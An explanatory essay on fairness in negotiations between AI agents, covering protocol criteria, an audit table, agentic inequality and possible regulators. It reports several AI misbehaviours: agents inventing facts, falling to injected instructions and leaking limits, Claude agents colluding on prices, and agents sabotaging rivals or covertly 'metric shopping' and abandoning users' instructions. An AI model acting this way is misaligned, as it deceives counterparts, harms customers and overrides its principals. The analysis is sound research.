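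Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter* is about programs that rival companies might build to share out work or schedule meetings. The companies would agree on the rules of negotiation first, and each would then design its own agent. According to *Protocols for Negotiation in literature*, a seminar summary of the book, the rules should meet five criteria:

- **Efficiency:** no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
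- **Stability:** no agent gains by departing from its expected strategy.
- **Simplicity:** negotiating takes little computation and few messages.
- **Distribution:** the agents don't need a central decision-maker.
- **Symmetry:** no agent has a special role.

Stability does the most to keep agents honest. In one of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples, two postmen start from the same office on a loop 8 units long. Each has letters that would take him all the way round, so they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, which averages 4 units each. If the first postman hides a letter for a nearby house, he seems to need only 6 units for his own letters. He can't reasonably agree to walk 8, so the other postman has to deliver all the declared letters. The liar then walks only 2 units, to deliver the hidden one.

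The remedy is to let the postmen agree to toss a weighted coin. The liar then has a 3/8 chance of walking the whole 8-unit loop. Otherwise, he still has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. He walks 4.25 units on average (3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2), so he would have done better to tell the truth.

The theory assumes that agents ignore future negotiations, that they all do the same tasks at the same cost and that no money changes hands. These assumptions fit the case of postmen better than that of people selling desks. The five criteria also leave out whether an agent understands its principal and how a deal affects anyone else. In his lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) adds that nobody should lose by taking part and that the outcome should be fair. He also defines symmetry more strictly, requiring that no agent start with a disadvantage. Project Deal's mixed markets met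 the 1994 definition because every agent followed the same rules, but failed the stricter one because some agents ran on a weaker model.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) worry more about failures of cooperation than about prices. They imagine agents escalating a minor trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks. In their alternative, "win-win AI negotiation", agents make commitments based on values. These commitments cover the outcomes the agents care about and the norms they will follow if something unexpected happens. Integrity checks would protect these agents from ruthless ones. Agents would also check whether they could justify a deal to each party and to the institutions that enforce it.

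In the desk sale, the buyer's agent might promise never to invent a rival offer and explain that the buyer needs somewhere to work by Monday. The seller's agent could then suggest the fast van, without either side revealing a limit. But a liar can make the same promise, and Edelman and colleagues list this problem among their open questions, along with how to assess an agent's integrity and how to evaluate whether a deal is justifiable. Until someone answers these questions, the proposal has aims but no test of whether an agent meets them. It also offers little to a person whose agent has already made a bad deal.

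*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes more detailed proposals, which cover whole markets of agents. It suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. The result should pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, meaning nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two holidaymakers start with 100 tokens each, and one pays 60 for a room by the beach while the other pays 20 for a room by the station. The result passes if the first prefers the beach room with 40 tokens left and the second prefers the station room with 80 left.

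Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same tokens, and that people without agents would need some other way to be counted. They would also accept a version of the test that checks for envy between agents rather than between people. That version is much weaker, because an agent that misjudges its principal's tastes, as many did in Project Swap, could report no envy on behalf of someone who would gladly change places. Equal tokens also can't help the desk buyer, who pays with her own money. The paper gives more guidance on records, privacy and oversight than on what an agent may tell its counterpart.

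### Ten criteria and how to test them

The table combines these lists with the failures in the earlier cases. An auditor could run each test on transcripts or results.

| Criterion | Test | Case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the principal | The principal and the agent separately rank deals they haven't discussed. | In Project Swap, they agreed on 61% of pairs. |
| A clear mandate | Two outsiders read the mandate and decide whether sample offers fall within it. They should agree. | In the simulated shops, buyers treated a budget as a price they should be willing to pay. |
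| Honesty | The auditor looks for a basis in the agent's instructions or documents for every factual claim it made. | An agent in Project Deal invented a house move. |
| Freedom from manipulation | The auditor replays the negotiation without the suspicious passage and compares the results. | Injected instructions raised breaches by 16 percentage points in Liu's tests. |
| Confidentiality | A separate model reads the messages and tries to guess each side's limit. | Depending on the model, Liu's agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. |
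| Little wasted surplus | The auditor compares the two sides' total gain with the best deal their true limits allowed. | About a third of the MIT negotiations failed. |
| Shares that don't depend on who bought the better model | The same two principals negotiate again with their models exchanged. | In Project Deal, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item. |
| A record the principal can check | The auditor plants an error in some records and counts how many principals find it. | One model often asked principals to approve amounts that nobody had offered. |
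| Redress | Testers complain about deals with known errors and time the corrections. | The desk buyer may have to pay the $90 her agent agreed to. |
| No harm to outsiders | The auditor compares prices with those that competing sellers would charge. | Agents in Anthropic's pricing games stopped competing. |

Shahidi and colleagues want agents to be "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful". Capability isn't in the table because a weak agent creates unfairness only when it bargains against a stronger one, and the seventh test measures that.

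That test needs roughly 250 runs with each model to have a four in five chance of detecting a $2.50 difference, if the price of the same item typically varies by about $10 between runs. Repeating a negotiation that many times would be impractical with human agents, but copies of AI agents can do it overnight.

Other tests need a baseline. A model can guess from a desk's advertisement alone that the buyer's limit is near $80, so messages leak information only if they improve that guess. An auditor also shouldn't expect two sides with private limits to reach every worthwhile deal, because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that self-interested parties sometimes have to miss one.

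Replaying a negotiation can show whether a passage changed the outcome, but not whether the passage was manipulative. Someone still has to decide whether it changed the outcome by giving the buyer a reason, as news of a real rival customer would. This is easy to decide when the passage is an injected instruction.

The efficiency test also requires knowing both sides' true limits. Neither side will want the other to see its limits, so a neutral auditor would have to hold them.

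### When both sides are happy and customers pay

The first nine criteria protect people who have an agent in the negotiation. Two firms could meet all nine and still agree to keep their prices high, which would leave both firms' customers worse off.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments from August in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods they could all buy at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, called Bertrand competition, customers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers in a single round should undercut each other until the price is close to cost.

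When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Repeated rounds can make such prices stable. Suppose three sellers pay $10 for an item, charge $16 and share 90 customers equally. Each makes $180 a round. A seller who cuts its price to $15 gets all 90 customers and makes $450, which is $270 more. But if the others respond by dropping to $10, it loses its usual $180 in every later round and is worse off after two such rounds. If all three expect this, they keep charging $16 without having to exchange messages.

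Sellers who compete until prices fall to cost end up charging the same price, so matching prices don't prove collusion. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't say how far above cost the prices settled when the agents couldn't talk. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel is defined by how its members would react to a price cut, which prices alone can't reveal. Agents may also set high prices because they misread their market. An auditor could distinguish this from a cartel by making one agent cut its price and watching whether the others punish it. The remedy depends on the cause, because better information might correct a misreading but wouldn't break up a cartel.

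*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) proposes judging agents by their prices instead of their reasoning, because the customer overpays whatever their reasoning. In its simulations, patient agents, which give weight to future profits, raised prices above the competitive level by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion also broke down when a language model faced a simpler learning program, because the simpler program couldn't interpret the model's attempts to cooperate. Two language models from different companies might not have the same difficulty.

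Larger markets may therefore protect customers, though Anthropic's games had as many as eight sellers and its report doesn't break down prices by number of sellers. Letting sellers talk to each other seems to remove much of the protection. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, every model tested in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* used a chat channel to agree on price floors, though this source is a forum post and deserves less weight than the papers.

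Competition law mainly targets agreements between people, so it may miss tacit collusion between agents that never make an agreement. Penalties also matter, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) contrasts fixed fines with damages that grow with the overcharge. If agents overcharge by $2 on 500,000 sales, customers lose $1 million, and a fixed fine of $200,000 leaves the firms with $800,000 of it. Damages equal to the overcharge would remove the profit only if the authorities always caught the firms. If they caught half of them, the damages would have to be twice as large.

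A marketplace and its sellers can also collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which the two independently learned strategies that complemented each other and exploited the biases of shopping agents. For example, many agents accept the first proposal they receive. Without communicating, a marketplace that earns a commission could put fast sellers first, and sellers could learn to reply fast with high prices.

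People without agents can lose as well. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products and papers described by people or by language models. The assistants favoured the model-written descriptions more than human judges did. Someone who writes her own advertisement for a desk could therefore lose a sale to a neighbour whose agent wrote his.

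### Loyalty and consideration

An agent that considers the other side may give away something that belongs to its principal. Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how easily this happens. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. All the models tested began sabotaging their rivals' work, but 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ended in a truce.

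In several of those runs, the agents held a contest for the best-performing version of the program, and the losers accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but no user had agreed to let a contest decide. The contest wasn't neutral either, because the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem fair and favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". In other runs, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to intervene, which respected all three users.

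A reasonable rule would separate how an agent bargains from what it gives up. The agent can be honest, explain its offers and look for deals that help both sides without permission, because none of this requires accepting less than its principal could fairly get. Giving up part of the principal's share out of kindness requires her permission, as it did in Project Swap.

Edelman and colleagues' standard of justifiability would go further. A price of $79 for the desk leaves the buyer with a gain of $1 and the seller with $29. She could object that at $65 both would gain $15, and the seller's only reply seems to be that she was willing to pay $79. If his agent has to accept her objection, he gets $14 less. That may be fairer, but his agent would then be working partly for her. A seller should know this before he delegates, and he will probably accept it only if buyers' agents follow the same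 standard.

### Confidentiality and efficiency

The desk buyer can get the fast van only by revealing that she is in a hurry, but agreeing on the desk's price first can limit how much the seller exploits this. Once the two sides settle on $65 with ordinary delivery, he can't raise that price when he learns of her hurry. He can still charge nearly all that fast delivery is worth to her, but she can refuse the van and keep the desk at $65. Whichever order they use, both sides gain if she takes the van. The method works less well when the terms depend on each other, as in a job offer, where salary, hours and location all affect whether the job is worth taking.

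Tomašev and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic tool that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The buyer's agent could prove that the buyer has enough money for a $70 desk without revealing her budget. This would reassure a seller who doubts that she can pay.

The proof doesn't show what she is willing to pay, though, and a seller who can demand several proofs can still work out her budget. He could ask whether she has at least $50, then $75, then $87, halving the range each time. Seven answers are enough to find any whole-dollar budget between $1 and $100, and he learns nearly as much from a refusal to answer as from a no. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to allow only one proof per sale, at the price the two sides have already agreed on.

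Records create a similar problem, because a buyer who could read the private notes of the seller's agent would learn the seller's limit. Each principal should therefore get the shared messages and her own agent's notes, while an auditor can open both agents' notes if there is a dispute.

### Equal shares and reward for preparation

An equal split still rewards the most useful preparation, which is finding better alternatives. If the buyer spends a morning visiting shops and finds the same desk for $60, her limit falls from $80 to $60. The midpoint between her limit and the seller's $50 then falls from $65 to $55, saving her $10. An equal split would not reward a cleverer opening offer or a model that haggles better, since neither changes what the desk is worth to her or what she could get elsewhere.

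Under the criterion in the table, a buyer may get more than half the surplus because she prepared well, but not because she paid for a better model. The effects of preparation and money are hard to separate in practice. In the MIT competition, results differed widely because of the instructions people wrote, and some of that difference reflects effort. But a company can buy preparation as easily as a better model by paying an expert to write its instructions, and a person with two jobs has less time to prepare by visiting shops.

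It seems more sensible to object first to advantages that cost the other side money and create nothing, since objecting to every advantage would leave nothing to negotiate about. The model upgrades in Project Deal are an example, because their effects on price nearly cancelled out. By contrast, finding another shop may create value, because the buyer may then get the desk from whoever can supply it most cheaply.

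Equality can also reduce the total gain, a loss that Tomašev and colleagues call the "price of fairness". The desk sale can avoid this loss, because with the fast van a price of $77.50 gives each side $22.50, half of the full $45 surplus. The loss appears when people can't compensate each other with money, as in a book swap where one person has the only book everyone wants.

### Remedies for unequal agents

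Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish whether people have an agent from how good it is and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technology because agents act as delegates and compete directly with each other. For example, you can lose money when you trade with a neighbour whose agent is better than yours, whereas his having a faster computer does you no harm.

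| Remedy | What it could equalise | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| A basic agent for everyone | access | legislators, or a marketplace for its own users |
| The same model for both sides | quality | marketplaces |
| A common mediator | quality | marketplaces, or both parties by agreement |
| Disclosure of the model and its test results | nothing directly, but people can respond | developers or legislators |
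| Matching agents of similar certified ability | quality | marketplaces, with independent testers |
| A limit on agents per person | quantity | marketplaces or legislators |

A free basic agent would help people who have none, perhaps most in trades where one side has far more practice. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent with experience from millions of transactions could give someone who buys a house once a decade the bargaining power of a frequent buyer. But if the other side can pay for a better agent, a gap remains, and that gap may be what matters in a negotiation. Project Deal's Haiku users had a competent agent, but on average they got worse deals than users with a stronger one.

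Giving both sides the same model would close more of the gap, but not all of it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that differences in performance between languages could worsen inequality, and that some people lack the skill to use agents well. Two people with the same model may therefore have unequal agents if one has to give instructions in a language the model handles badly.

Giving everyone the same model could also make collusion easier. In one of Anthropic's experiments with copies of a model, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Sellers' agents that all reason the same way may easily settle on the same high price. A marketplace could reduce this danger by giving different sellers different models, while keeping the buyer's and seller's models in each deal equally capable.

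If both sides trust whoever built it, a common mediator can settle the terms itself, so the agents don't have to compete. Edelman and colleagues suggest a different kind of AI intermediary, which could help consumers who face large companies. It would negotiate for thousands of people at once and pay suppliers according to how much their customers benefit. An intermediary that could move 10,000 households to a competitor would have far more power over an internet provider than one household does. But it would have to represent people who want different things, and Project Swap's agents struggled to understand even one person each.

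Disclosing which model an agent uses is easy, but its value depends on who receives the information. A seller who learns which model the buyer uses can practise against a copy of it, so telling the counterpart may make things worse for the weaker side. The information is more useful to the principal. A service could rerun a sample of its customers' negotiations in simulation with a stronger model and tell them how much they would typically have saved. Few companies would do this voluntarily, because it would advertise a competitor's product.

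*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, and warns that no solution is likely to be easy. Matching agents this way limits which sellers a buyer can meet, so she may not find the desk she wants. Suppose she gains $15 from a deal with an equally matched agent and $12.50 from a deal with a stronger one. Matching leaves her worse off if it cuts her chance of finding a seller by more than a sixth. When the disadvantage is as small as it was in Project Deal, most buyers would probably be better off in the larger market.

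None of these measures stops a rich user from running a thousand agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting certain allocations, such as starting currency, to people who can prove that they are unique humans, so that nobody can collect several shares under false identities. A marketplace could use the same check to limit the number of agents per person. Existing methods of proving this rely on other people vouching for the user or on biometric data such as an iris scan, which many people would reasonably refuse to provide for an ordinary purchase.

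### Who could impose the rules

Developers can do the most about honesty, since they train the models and can test them before release. They have little reason to equalise bargaining power, because a model that gets better prices is easier to sell. A developer acting alone also can't control what its competitors' agents do.

Marketplaces could impose most of the remaining rules fastest, because they can supply models, keep records, hold payments and exclude agents that break the rules. But they have their own interests, especially if they earn a commission on each sale. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could do much to reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. If platforms choose everyone's agent and judge every complaint, they will get much of that power back. A marketplace that enforces fairness rules should therefore let users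 bring their own agent and let somebody else hear appeals.

Appeals become harder when the buyer's agent belongs to one platform and the seller's to another. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes across platforms. He asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, also list disputes between automated systems among the problems companies have yet to solve. They doubt that people will delegate important tasks to systems whose decisions they can't contest, and see this as a reason for companies to act early. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't the company's customers and so can't take their business elsewhere.

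Legislators are therefore most needed to address collusion and to provide redress across platforms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators might revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and that the law might even forbid dealings with unregistered agents. Under their proposal, automated monitors would flag suspicious transactions, a second automated layer would place temporary holds on them, and people would review only the most complex, novel or serious cases. This could work for price-fixing in a private channel, where the messages are evidence. Collusion would be much harder to detect if sellers' agents only watched each other's public prices, because the monitors would first have to estimate the competitive price.

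Tomašev and colleagues also propose treating a group of coordinated agents as a single legally responsible entity, much like a corporation. This is sensible when the agents all belong to one firm, which could otherwise escape blame by dividing a decision among a hundred of them. It is harder to justify for rival firms, because if three sellers' agents reached the same high price without exchanging a message, each firm would have to answer for the others' conduct. A narrower law could require each firm to test its pricing agent against copies of its competitors' likely agents before using it, and make the firm liable for the overcharge if it skipped the test or ignored the result.
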